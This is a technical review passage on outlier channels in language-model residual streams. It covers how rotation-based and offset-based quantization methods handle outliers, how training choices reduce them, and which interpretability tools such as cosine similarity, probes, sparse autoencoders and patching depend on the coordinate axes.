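Rotation spreads an outlier over all the channels. *QuaRot* uses Hadamard matrices, whose entries are all $\pm 1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of channels. In a stream with 4,096 channels, such a matrix turns an outlier of 60 in one channel into $\pm 60/64 \approx \pm 0.94$ in every channel.

The residual stream has rotation symmetry, so QuaRot can multiply this rotation into the matrices that write to and read from the stream without changing predictions or adding computation at run time. With 4-bit weights, activations, and stored keys and values, LLaMA-2 70B's perplexity rose by at most 0.47. Rotated LLaMA-2 models lost no performance at 6 or 8 bits, even without sample texts to set the quantization step sizes.

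*SpinQuant* (2024) learns the rotations instead of drawing them at random. On a 70-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights and activations, it averaged 71.0 on a set of accuracy tests. GPTQ, which only rounds the weights more carefully, averaged 35.5. GPTQ scored 71.6 with 8-bit activations, so its drop comes from quantizing the activations to 4 bits.

The stream's symmetry doesn't extend inside a feed-forward layer, where functions act on each number separately, so rotating the input of $W_{out}$ takes an extra Hadamard multiplication at run time. Without these rotations, *SpinQuant* averaged only 61.0, and perplexity was 7.3 instead of 3.8. *SmoothRot* (Czakó, Kertész and Szénási, 2025) explains that normalization shrinks most massive activations before they reach the attention layers, but nothing normalizes the input of $W_{out}$, where values can exceed 1,000. It rescales the channels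 there as SmoothQuant does and then rotates them, which lowered the 4-bit perplexity of LLaMA-2 7B from 8.33 to 7.51, against 5.47 at 16 bits. With the weights also rounded by GPTQ, both versions scored 6.11, so the benefit depends on how the rest of the model is quantized.

Learning rotations by the model's prediction error is expensive, because the whole model has to be in memory. For Llama 3 70B, SpinQuant needs at least four high-end GPUs. Akhondzadeh, Bojchevski and colleagues (2025), in *KurTail*, need one, because they optimize the kurtosis of the activations instead:

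1. Run the model on a few hundred text samples, one layer at a time, and store the inputs to each attention and feed-forward layer.
2. Adjust one rotation, shared by all layers, until the kurtosis of the rotated inputs is as close as possible to 1.8, the value for a uniform distribution.
3. Multiply the rotation into the weights.

KurTail aims for uniformly distributed values because they suit evenly spaced quantization levels. A random rotation typically gives a kurtosis of about 3, which is higher than a uniform distribution's. KurTail's perplexity was 15.5% lower than QuaRot's and 2.9% lower than SpinQuant's.

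### Turning the outlier into an offset

A rotation preserves the outlier's total size, so the outlier still reduces precision. Suppose it holds 0.9 of a normalized vector's length. After a random Hadamard rotation, each entry is $+0.9$ or $-0.9$ from the outlier, plus variation of about 0.44 from the other dimensions. The rounding levels must cover both parts, although the smaller one carries most of the information about the text.

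Wang, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *OffQ*, remove the larger part by giving it the same sign everywhere:

1. In each of a set of sample texts, pick the token with the largest single entry, and find the main direction these tokens share.
2. Rotate the stream so that this direction becomes the first channel.
3. Apply a Hadamard rotation that adds the first channel to every channel with a plus sign.
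4. Absorb the resulting constant in the zero-point when rounding.

If two channels hold 60 and 1, step 3 turns them into $61/\sqrt2\approx43.1$ and $59/\sqrt2\approx41.7$. Subtracting their mean, 42.4, leaves 0.7 and −0.7, which fit a small range.

Tokens can have several outlier directions, so OffQ divides the channels into groups of 128, each with its own step and zero-point. This raises average storage from 4 to 4.25 bits per value. Wang and colleagues compared methods by their average accuracy on eight question-answering tests, with weights, activations, and stored keys and values all at 4 bits.

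| Method | What it does about outliers | Llama 3 8B perplexity | Llama 3 8B accuracy | Llama 3 70B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (16 bits) | – | 6.1 | 67.1 | 2.9 |
| GPTQ | nothing; rounds weights carefully | 166.3 | 39.8 | 11,655 |
| QUIK | keeps some channels in higher precision | 14.2 | 51.6 | 8.0 |
| QuaRot | random rotation | 7.8 | 62.1 | 5.7 |
| SpinQuant | learned rotation | 7.4 | 63.8 | 6.2 |
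| KurTail | rotation learned from kurtosis | 7.2 | 64.6 | 4.2 |
| ResQ | rotation, with 1/8 of channels in higher precision | 7.1 | 63.9 | 4.1 |
| OffQ | rotation and offsets | 7.0 | 65.5 | 3.9 |

Even the best method raises the larger model's perplexity by about a third. The comparison also favours OffQ somewhat, because OffQ used one activation step per group while the other methods used one per token. Per-group steps need special multiplication routines, and Wang and colleagues don't report how fast their models run.

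Random rotation alone can still fail badly. On Qwen 2.5 7B, QuaRot's accuracy was 38.4%, close to GPTQ's 34.9%. OffQ reached 66.2%, and the 16-bit model scored 68.5%. Wang and colleagues point to the bias terms in Qwen 2.5's attention layers, which add a constant to the keys, creating outliers unrelated to the residual stream.

### Preventing outliers during training

Developers can also train a model that has few outliers to begin with. He et al. converted the weights and activations of their 125-million-parameter models to 8 bits after training. The kurtosis in the table is that of channel RMS, averaged over layers.

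| Model and training | Kurtosis | Perplexity before | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm, default AdamW | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 |
| Standard, no dropout, higher learning rate | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard, the same with larger $\epsilon$ | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 |
| Standard, SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Gated attention, no dropout, higher learning rate | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.04 |
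| Gated attention, the same with larger $\epsilon$ | 16.0 | 14.78 | 15.54 |
| Outlier Protected block, default AdamW | 3.6 | 15.64 | 16.01 |
| Outlier Protected block, SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

Quantization raised the default model's perplexity by 47 points. Changing the optimizer to SOAP cut that increase to 1.6 points, and using SOAP with the Outlier Protected block cut it to 0.16. The very high figures are rough. For example, the default model's perplexity of 63.4 after quantization has a standard deviation of 50 across three random choices of the sample text used to set the quantization steps.

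Kaul and colleagues rounded only the weights to 4 bits, with a simple asymmetric scheme. They trained the standard models with Adam and ordinary softmax, and the others with OrthoAdam and softmax-1. The kurtosis is for the standard model's activations at tokens after the first.

| Model | Kurtosis, standard | Rise in perplexity, standard | Rise in perplexity, OrthoAdam and softmax-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
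| GPT-2, 60 million parameters | 77.9 | 36.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-2, 130 million | 141.5 | 657 | 1.2 |
| GPT-2, 350 million | 161.8 | 118,491 | 0.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.4 billion | 351.9 | 3,564 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA-2, 130 million | 170.0 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

Outliers in the activations matter even when only the weights are rounded, because the weight matrices have outliers too. Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights are those acting on the outlier channels, such as the weights that write to them.

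The damage depends on how many values share a rounding step. When Kaul and colleagues converted weights and activations to 8 bits with one step for each matrix, the standard 1.4-billion-parameter model's perplexity rose from 13.4 to 45.1. With a separate step for each channel, it rose only to 13.7.

The same caution applies to the trillion-token comparison by Park and colleagues. After simple 4-bit rounding, their outlier-free model averaged 35.7 over ten benchmarks, and the Adam model averaged 26.5. Twelve public models of similar size scored between 26.2 and 29.3 after the same rounding, which is close to chance on several of the benchmarks.

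Training without outliers still helps with better quantization methods, but far less than with simple rounding. In 4-bit tests on Wikipedia text, perplexity with simple rounding was 14,476 for the Adam model and 46 for the outlier-free model. With QuaRot it was 16.6 and 14.4, and with SpinQuant 14.9 and 13.7.

Qiu and colleagues tested larger models, with 24.6 billion parameters, in a 4-bit floating-point format. The baseline, which has gated attention and an outlier dimension, fell from an average score of 52.7 to 50.9 over 11 benchmarks. The model with GatedNorm fell from 54.8 to 53.4. PreAffine, which moves the outlier out of the stream and into a learned multiplier, fell the most, from 53.0 to 49.8. A smaller outlier in the stream therefore doesn't always make a model easier to quantize. The baseline's loss may be small because its very small gains on the outlier channel shrink the outlier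 before it reaches the next layer's matrices.

### Kurtosis as a predictor of the damage

If outliers make quantization hard, models with higher kurtosis should lose more performance when quantized. He and colleagues conclude that kurtosis and quantization loss are strongly correlated, and their table broadly supports this. Every standard model trained with AdamW had a kurtosis above 25, and its perplexity rose by more than 40 points when quantized, while every Outlier Protected model had a kurtosis of 12 or less and a rise of under 1 point.

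Within that pattern, kurtosis is a poor predictor of how much perplexity rises under quantization. Raising $\epsilon$ lowered the standard model's kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6, but its 8-bit perplexity rose from 59 to 216. Quantization raised perplexity by 2 points in a gated-attention model with a kurtosis of 28.8 and by 47 points in a standard model with a kurtosis of 25.6. Another gated model had three times the kurtosis of the standard SOAP model, but its perplexity rose half as much.

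In the other studies, too, higher kurtosis did not always mean worse results after quantization. Kaul and colleagues' LLaMA-2 model had a higher kurtosis than their 130-million-parameter GPT-2, but quantization raised its perplexity by 4, compared with 657 for the GPT-2. In Park and colleagues' ablation, a model trained entirely with Muon had an excess kurtosis of 361 and a 4-bit perplexity of about 800,000, while another Muon model with an excess kurtosis of 703 had a perplexity of 115.

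Vlassis and colleagues tested the prediction. For each model size, they trained models with different optimizers to the same validation loss, then rounded weights and layer inputs to 4 bits. The table gives average accuracy on three tests after rounding.

| Optimizer | 125 million parameters | 760 million | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 45.2 | 59.2 | 62.5 |
| Muon | 45.2 | 50.0 | 47.8 |
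| Shampoo | 45.7 | 59.3 | 63.9 |
| SOAP | 46.4 | 46.2 | – |

Shampoo's models had the highest max-to-median ratio and kept the most accuracy at most sizes. Muon's had the lowest ratio and lost a lot of accuracy at the larger sizes. Across the 760-million-parameter models, neither the ratio nor kurtosis correlated much with accuracy after rounding.

These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. SOAP did slightly better than AdamW at 125 million parameters, the size He and colleagues tested, and fell behind only in larger models. Muon's weakness also fits Park and colleagues' ablation, in which a model trained with Muon but without the other two changes had a 4-bit perplexity of about 10,000.

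Vlassis and colleagues explain the failure of the outlier measures by how errors build up. The ratio describes the rounding error in one place, but each layer also receives the errors of all the layers before it. Let $f$ be a layer, $f^q$ its rounded version, $h$ its input in the original model and $h^q$ its input in the rounded model. They split the total error in the output, $f^q(h^q)-f(h)$, into two parts:

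$$a=\tfrac12\big[f^q(h^q)-f^q(h)+f(h^q)-f(h)\big],\qquad b=\tfrac12\big[f^q(h^q)-f(h^q)+f^q(h)-f(h)\big].$$

The total error in a quantized layer's output is exactly the sum of the error from its changed input and the error from rounding the layer itself. Dividing the squared length of this total by that of the original output gives a relative error that can be tracked through the network, and this measure correlated strongly with accuracy. A model with modest outliers can therefore still quantize badly if its layers amplify the errors they receive.

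How easily a model quantizes is limited evidence about what causes outliers. A change in training can make a model easier to quantize without reducing its outliers, and a model with few outliers can still quantize badly. Claims about causes therefore need direct measurements of the residual stream.

### Training in 4-bit formats

Newer hardware can also do much of the training in 4 bits. NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit floating-point format, can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign, and each block of 16 neighbouring numbers has its own scale. If one number in a block is 60, the scale is 10, and every number in that block with magnitude below 2.5 becomes zero. The outlier affects only the 15 other numbers in its block.

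Training loss is still slightly higher than with 16-bit arithmetic. In a review of recent methods, Dong and colleagues report that Nvidia's recipe left a loss gap of about 1% on a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, which grew to 1.5% as the learning rate declined. Several other recipes apply Hadamard transformations during training, for the same reason QuaRot applies them afterwards.

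Dong and colleagues tracked outliers through 4-bit training runs. Large values moved from channel to channel between about steps 400 and 5,400, then settled in a few fixed channels. Similarly, in McClendon and colleagues' 51-million-parameter model, the largest channel kept changing until about step 5,000. Models with linear attention had milder outliers overall than models with softmax attention, but individual blocks still had large spikes, and block-wise rounding is sensitive to those.

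Outliers eventually settle in the same channels, so a training program doesn't need to search for them at every step. Dong and colleagues' Hot-Channel Patch periodically lists the largest channels, computes what rounding loses in them, and adds it back to the layer's output. This is similar to LLM.int8(), which also gave a few channels more precision. Their full recipe also keeps the most sensitive matrices, such as the one that produces the values in softmax attention, in higher precision. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model with linear attention, trained on 60 billion tokens, it reduced the loss gap to 16-bit training from 0.94% to 0.58%.

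The optimizer also affects how much accuracy a model loses to quantization. Vlassis and colleagues trained models with 4-bit arithmetic in the forward pass only, applying a Hadamard transformation to the inputs and weights of each matrix multiplication before rounding. Muon produced the best models at most sizes without rounding, but Shampoo's models lost the least accuracy from 4-bit training at almost every size.

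## Whether interpretability must respect the coordinate axes

Quantization engineers rotate the residual stream whenever it helps with rounding, and the model's predictions survive. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a model's internal numbers represent, need to know whether the same rotation would scramble something they could otherwise have read. Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "privileged basis", which can mean any of these:

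- The values in single channels have different statistics from the values along other directions.
- A single channel tracks something a person can name.
- The model needs these particular axes to compute what it computes.

The claim about statistics holds for standard transformers trained with Adam. Their high kurtosis, which a random rotation removes, is direct evidence for this claim but can't support either of the other two.

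Pre-norm models don't seem to need the coordinate axes to perform well. When Elhage and colleagues trained models whose layers read from and wrote to the residual stream through random rotations, the loss was essentially the same as without them. The answer is less clear for BERT, because its normalization gains multiply the stream itself, so its architecture can't express an exact rotated copy of the model. A BERT trained with a rotated stream might still do as well, but that is a guess.

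The damage from deleting an outlier channel shows only that the model relies on the channel's value, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that the axes matter. If a Hadamard rotation spread the outlier evenly over all the channels, deleting any one channel would do almost nothing, but deleting the whole rotated direction would do the same damage as deleting the original outlier channel.

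The evidence is mostly against ordinary channels being individually meaningful. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) scored how interpretable directions in the residual streams of small Pythia models are. GPT-4 described the pattern in texts on which a direction was active, GPT-3.5 used the description to guess the direction's activity on other texts, and the score was the correlation between the guessed and real activity. Single channels scored no better than random directions. Channel 21, which best represented apostrophes, responded mostly to them at its highest values but to a mix of tokens at all others. De Varda and colleagues matched channels across random seeds and also found only a tiny advantage over a random rotation.

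Outlier channels could still be the exception.

### What outlier channels encode

Puccetti and colleagues ran Wikipedia text through BERT and correlated the size of each outlier channel's value with how often the token occurs in the training data. Channels 308 and 381 both correlated with frequency much more than random channels did. In channel 381, the correlation peaked in the middle layers, and deleting the channel did the most harm in layers 4 to 6. Channel 308's correlation was strongest in the early layers, but deleting it hurt word prediction more in the late ones, so tracking frequency can't be the only way it is useful.

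The same channels affect attention. In BERT's tenth layer, many heads send most tokens' attention to punctuation and to the markers that open and close each text. When Puccetti and colleagues zeroed the outliers, this pattern vanished.

Macocco and colleagues compared the next-token predictions of eight models with the last layer intact, with its outlier channels set to zero, and with all its other channels set to zero.

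| Model | Outlier channels | Accuracy (%) | Outliers zeroed | Only outliers kept | Distinct tokens predicted | Distinct tokens, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-8b | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo2-13b | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 | 8,317 | 13,320 |
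| Qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13b | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| Stable-12b | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Zeroing the same number of random channels never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In the first five models, removing the outlier channels made predictions more varied, while keeping only those channels made the models predict a handful of very common tokens. Pythia-12b with only its 36 outlier channels predicted "the" 15,272 times. This is a reasonable strategy, since "the" and "a" are the right answer 7.5% of the time. The last three models don't fit the pattern, so predicting frequent tokens is a common but not universal use of outlier channels.

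BERT, by contrast, predicted frequent tokens more often and rare ones less without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in the type of model and the definition of an outlier. The size of the intervention may matter as much. Puccetti and colleagues normally deleted the outliers in every layer, and a badly damaged language model might predict common words regardless of what the deleted channels did.

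A third study followed one channel through the first 600 steps of training a GPT-2-scale model with 768 channels. At the random start, the vector for "the" happened to have −3.7 in channel 275, its most extreme entry. Because "the" makes up 3.4% of the text, channel 275 had one of the most lopsided averages of all the channels. The rest went roughly like this:

1. On the first step, the unembedding learned to link negative values in channel 275 with the tokens that follow "the", which tend to be common.
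2. On the second step, the feed-forward layers found that pushing the channel further negative made common tokens more likely, and 98% of all tokens moved that way.
3. The larger negative values then strengthened the link in the unembedding, and the cycle continued.

By step 600, a vector entirely in channel 275 made the model predict each token with roughly its overall frequency in the training text. Feed-forward units that fire on ambiguous text can increase the model's uncertainty by making the channel more negative, and units that fire on a definite fact can reduce it by making the channel less negative. The model's unembedding had no bias, which could have stored the token frequencies directly, and this made it more useful to represent them in the residual stream.

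Even here, the readable direction combines three channels. The vector that best reproduced the token frequencies had about half its weight in channel 275 and about a quarter each in channels 360 and 573. Channel 360 is biased towards words that open a document, and channel 573 towards fragments in the middle of a word. The loop also explains why channel 275 grew instead of channel 274, but not why the direction narrowed to three channels, even though the average token vector started with entries in all 768.

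### Task information, or a constant

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, make the strongest case that an outlier channel can hold information about the particular input. They fine-tuned eight small models on five yes-or-no language tasks, found the channel that varied most across sentences, and replaced the classifier with a threshold on its value. GPT-2's average accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 79.7%, and its accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell from 91.77% to 91.69%. The three most variable channels in GPT-2 were the same before and after fine-tuning.

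In BERT and RoBERTa the threshold did much worse, with relative drops of 16% and 19%. Other channels sometimes worked where the most variable one failed. On a question-answering task, thresholding BERT's most variable channel lost about 22% of the accuracy, while thresholding its fifth most variable channel lost 0.56%.

I would not read too much into one channel doing a task → this is a two-way decision.

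A linear classifier with two classes decides by a single direction, so a fine-tuned model must contain at least one direction that determines its answer. Rudman and colleagues found that in GPT-2 the answer also shows up in a channel that was an outlier before fine-tuning. They didn't test how well random directions would do, and their largest model had 410 million parameters.

Macocco and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, describing the channels they studied as acting like a constant term. When Pythia-12b correctly predicts "States", its outlier channels still add about 5 to the score for "the", which multiplies the odds of "the" by about 150. They add as much when "the" is the right answer. The model still predicts "States" because the other channels add even more to its score. If a channel pushes the same way on every input, an analyst learns nothing about the input by reading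 it.

Timkey and van Schijndel also found little input-specific content. The most variable channels in the four models they studied mainly distinguished full stops and the first position in the text from other tokens. Zeroing a channel that dominated cosine similarity in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the predictions.

These views may be compatible, since a channel with a large constant value and a small variation around it could carry a frequency bonus in the constant and a degree of confidence in the variation. Replacing the channel with its average would separate the two, because it removes only the variation. Macocco and colleagues zeroed the channel instead, which removes both.

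### Which tools depend on the axes

Suppose two analysts study the same pre-norm model, with its normalization gains folded into the matrices that read from the residual stream, but one of them uses a copy whose residual stream has been rotated. The interpretability tool they use determines whether they get the same result.

| Tool | Does a rotation change the result? |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, with or without subtracting the average vector | no |
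| Cosine similarity after dividing each channel by its standard deviation | yes |
| Principal components | no, unless the analyst standardizes each channel first |
| Sparse autoencoder | not its objective, unless the analyst standardizes each channel first |
| Linear probe | no with a penalty on squared weights, yes with a penalty on absolute weights |
| Zeroing one channel | yes |
| Activation patching | no for whole vectors or directions, yes for single channels |
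| Steering by adding a vector | no |

Many rotation-invariant interpretability tools still give misleading results when the residual stream has outliers, because one direction dominates the vectors whether or not it lies along an axis.

### A cosine that one channel decides

XLNet's channel 667 averages 180 in the final layer, and the other 767 channels average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The squared length of a typical token vector is then about $180^2 = 32{,}400$ from channel 667 and $767\times0.60\approx460$ from everything else. For two unrelated tokens, the other channels add only about 5 to the dot product, so

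$$\cos\approx\frac{32{,}400+5}{32{,}400+460}\approx0.986.$$

The table varies the two parts separately.

| Channel 667 in the two tokens | Other 767 channels | Cosine | Cosine without channel 667 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 and 180 | identical | 1.000 | 1 |
| 180 and 180 | unrelated | 0.986 | 0.01 |
| 180 and 180 | exact opposites | 0.972 | −1 |
| 180 and 90 | identical | 0.993 | 1 |
| 180 and 90 | unrelated | 0.966 | 0.01 |

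The 767 channels other than channel 667 can move the cosine similarity between two tokens only within the range 0.972 to 1. Halving channel 667 in one of two unrelated tokens lowers the cosine more than reversing all the other channels does.

To test how much cosine similarity depends on individual channels, Timkey and van Schijndel computed the cosines of 500,000 token pairs, recomputed them without the channel that contributed most, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. The new cosines explained 2.8% of the variation for XLNet's last layer, 4.6% for BERT's next-to-last layer, 82% for GPT-2's last layer, and 99.8% for word2vec. Removing three channels from GPT-2's last layer reduced its figure to 23%.

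They then tried several repairs and compared the resulting word-pair similarities with human ratings. Subtracting the average vector helped in most layers, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier channels also vary a lot. If channel 667 had a standard deviation of 20, it would still contribute $20^2=400$ to the squared length on average after the subtraction, nearly as much as all the other channels combined. Dividing each channel by its standard deviation reduces that contribution to 1, and this worked best overall.

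Standardizing the channels works only because the large variation lies along a channel. After a random rotation, every channel would have a variance of about 1.1, so dividing by the standard deviations would change almost nothing and the dominant direction would remain. Removing the top few principal components doesn't depend on the axes. It was also generally effective, but Timkey and van Schijndel found that it failed in GPT-2's last layer no matter how many components they removed. Using the axes can therefore give a better similarity measure for a standard model.

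### Principal components and probes

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Rotating the stream rotates those directions without changing the variances. With outliers, however, the first component may be little more than the outlier's own variation. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) includes a sensible check for this kind of problem in Gemma 3 4B, correlating the first component with the length of the vectors and then repeating the analysis after scaling every vector to length 1. In the XLNet example, scaling turns outliers of 180 and 90 into 0.993 and 0.973, which removes most of the difference between them.

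A linear probe predicts some property of the text from a weighted sum of the channels. Rotating the stream rotates the best weights but doesn't change a penalty on their squared size. That penalty still favours large components. A channel with a standard deviation of 20 needs a weight 26 times smaller than one with 0.77 to have the same effect, so a penalized probe will rely on the outlier if it is at all informative. A penalty on absolute weights pushes most of them to exactly zero, so the probe uses few channels and its results depend on the choice of axes.

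### Sparse autoencoders and the outliers

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction, or latent, stands for one nameable feature. Cunningham and colleagues used

$$c=\mathrm{ReLU}(Mx+b),\qquad \hat x=M^\top c,\qquad L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert c\rVert_1,$$

where the rows of $M$ are the dictionary, ReLU replaces negatives by zero, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly training favours few active latents. If $x$ becomes $Qx$, replacing $M$ by $MQ^\top$ gives the same $c$ and the same loss. The best dictionary therefore rotates with the stream. The catch is that researchers usually train autoencoders with Adam, as Cunningham and colleagues did, and Adam doesn't treat all axes alike. Two autoencoders trained on a stream and its rotated copy could end up somewhat different.

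Preprocessing has a clearer effect. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) divides every vector by one number, the root mean square length, which a rotation doesn't change. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) standardizes its inputs with a mean and standard deviation, and when each channel has its own, the result depends on the axes. Dividing by one number preserves the outlier's share of the error. In the XLNet example, the other 767 channels would make up 1.4% of the squared length. Standardizing each channel removes that imbalance but amplifies channels that barely vary, including their noise.

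A dominant direction also distorts the usual quality score, which is the share of the variance that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. If one direction holds 95% of the variance, an autoencoder that perfectly reproduces only that direction gets a seemingly good score of 5%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds a second score that leaves out the first principal component. In this example, the second score would be 100%. It uses no channel indices, so it works for a dominant direction in any orientation.

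Cunningham and colleagues found one learned feature that lines up with an outlier channel. It was the top result when they looked for the latent most active on an apostrophe, and it reads mainly from that channel. Their real apostrophe feature read from many channels, of which channel 21 was only the tenth most important. A study comparing Adam with SGD on children's stories also mentions early evidence of alignment, without figures. Neither study counted how many features load on outlier channels, which would be an easy test to run.

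The architecture does privilege the axes inside the feed-forward layer. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an autoencoder trained on this layer in a one-layer model. A single unit explained 4% of the learned directions well, 2 to 10 units explained another 4%, and the remaining 92% were spread over many units. Kurtosis still showed that the units' axes were privileged. A basis can therefore be statistically special even when most features are not aligned with it.

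Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, study latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, although sparse autoencoders are supposed to find sparse features. They removed the directions these latents cover from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on the result, which learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of equally many ordinary latents did not have this effect. The dense latents therefore come from the residual stream and not from a quirk of training.

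Most of the densest latents form pairs pointing in opposite directions. Latents can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two to cover a line in both directions. An outlier channel that varies around its average on every token is the kind of signal that would produce such a pair. Some dense latents reproduce the stream's first principal component. Others lie in a subspace that accounts for much of the stream's length but that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. When Sun, Stolfo and colleagues deleted one pair of these, the model's predictions became more certain, and the effect shrank when they held the normalization's divisor fixed. This is also rescaling through normalization, but the subspace is defined by the unembedding rather than by individual channels.

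### Changing the activations

Ablation, patching and steering alter the residual stream to test how the output changes. Zeroing one channel depends on the axes by definition, and it does more than remove that channel's information. A large outlier shrinks the other channels during normalization, so zeroing it enlarges everything else that the next layer reads, and some of the damage comes from this change of scale. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues separated the two effects by holding the normalization divisor fixed.

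Activation patching copies values from a run on one text into a run on another. Copying a whole vector, or its component along a chosen direction, gives the same result in any axes. Cunningham and colleagues patched dictionary features in Pythia-410M on sentences where the model has to work out who received a gift, and needed fewer patches than with principal components to get the same change in output. Patching tests an outlier's content much better than zeroing does. If the channel holds 180 on one text and 178 on the other, patching changes it by 2, while zeroing changes it by 180.

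Steering adds a vector to the stream to change the model's behaviour. The axes don't matter for this, but the outlier distorts the steering strength when it is set relative to the stream's length. In the XLNet example, the stream's length is about 181, or about 21 without channel 667. A steering vector set to 10% of the stream's length would have a length of about 18, nearly that of all the other channels combined.

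### Directions privileged by content

Two pieces of work from 2026 use "privileged" in a sense unrelated to channels. In a post on the results behind *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda removes the unembedding direction for the token the model is about to predict, then sorts the remaining directions by how much they vary across prompts. The few that vary most, about four for controlled prompts, form a group called D, and the next group is S.

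Guda then scrambled each group with a fixed random rotation at every step of text generation. Unlike a change of axes, this damages the model, because the layers that read the stream were unchanged. Scrambling D changed the first generated token in 64% of cases and turned 42% of the outputs into a different kind of response. The figure was 9% for S and 1.5% for twelve random directions. The random directions are a weak control because they hold far less variation than D, so scrambling them disturbs the vector less.

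Guda also stresses that the prediction direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variation. But almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space this large. With 4,096 channels, a random direction would typically lie about 89.3 degrees from a given axis, so the prediction direction is, if anything, closer to the main directions than a random one would be.

Elhage and colleagues found unusual statistics in single channels, but their rotated models still worked. The post's opening claim that trained models don't behave as the rotation argument predicts therefore confuses having unusual statistics along the coordinate axes with needing those axes.

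The other work, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measures how a small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ would change the final layer's stream at the same and later positions in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts. Multiplying the resulting matrix $J_\ell$ by the unembedding $W_U$ gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, roughly the direction that makes the model more likely to say that token at some point. For instance, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the directions for "halfway" and "done" were active although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

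Anthropic calls these directions mechanistically privileged because the model's weights read from and write to them more broadly than they do other directions. When these directions were suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (July 6, 2026), compares them to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and control.

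None of this implies a special role for channel 308. In a rotated model, $J_\ell$ becomes $QJ_\ell Q^\top$ and $W_U$ becomes $W_UQ^\top$, so their product gives every token the same score on the rotated vector as before. These directions also outnumber the channels, so they can't all be axes. Guda's groups rotate with the stream too. Both are evidence that a model needs some directions more than others, but neither shows that it needs particular axes.

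### What to do in practice

The easiest safeguard is to repeat an analysis on a randomly rotated copy of the activations. If the conclusion stays the same, it did not depend on the axes. If it changes, some step processed each channel separately, and the analyst has to decide whether that step helped, as standardizing did for cosine similarity, or created the finding.

A useful first step is to plot the average and standard deviation of every channel, keeping the first token separate because its massive activations would swamp the rest. A cosine near 1 between a few random token pairs suggests that one direction dominates. Replacing a channel that stands out with its average shows whether its variation matters. Deleting the same number of random channels is a poor comparison because they contribute almost none of the vector's length. Claims that a channel has a particular meaning need a comparison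 with random directions, which Cunningham and colleagues made and Rudman and colleagues did not.

Most of the channel-by-channel precautions are unnecessary for a model trained to have few outliers, such as those of Kaul and colleagues or Park and colleagues. Its channels have similar scales, so standardizing them does little, and no single channel is worth deleting. The warning about cosines still applies, because He and colleagues' results suggest that a large component shared by many tokens can remain, spread over many channels. Each channel of a rotated XLNet would look ordinary, but two unrelated tokens would still have a cosine of 0.986. A frequency bonus that a standard model keeps in a few conspicuous channels would also be harder to find in a model with few outliers, and an analyst would have to use the unembedding or the principal components.
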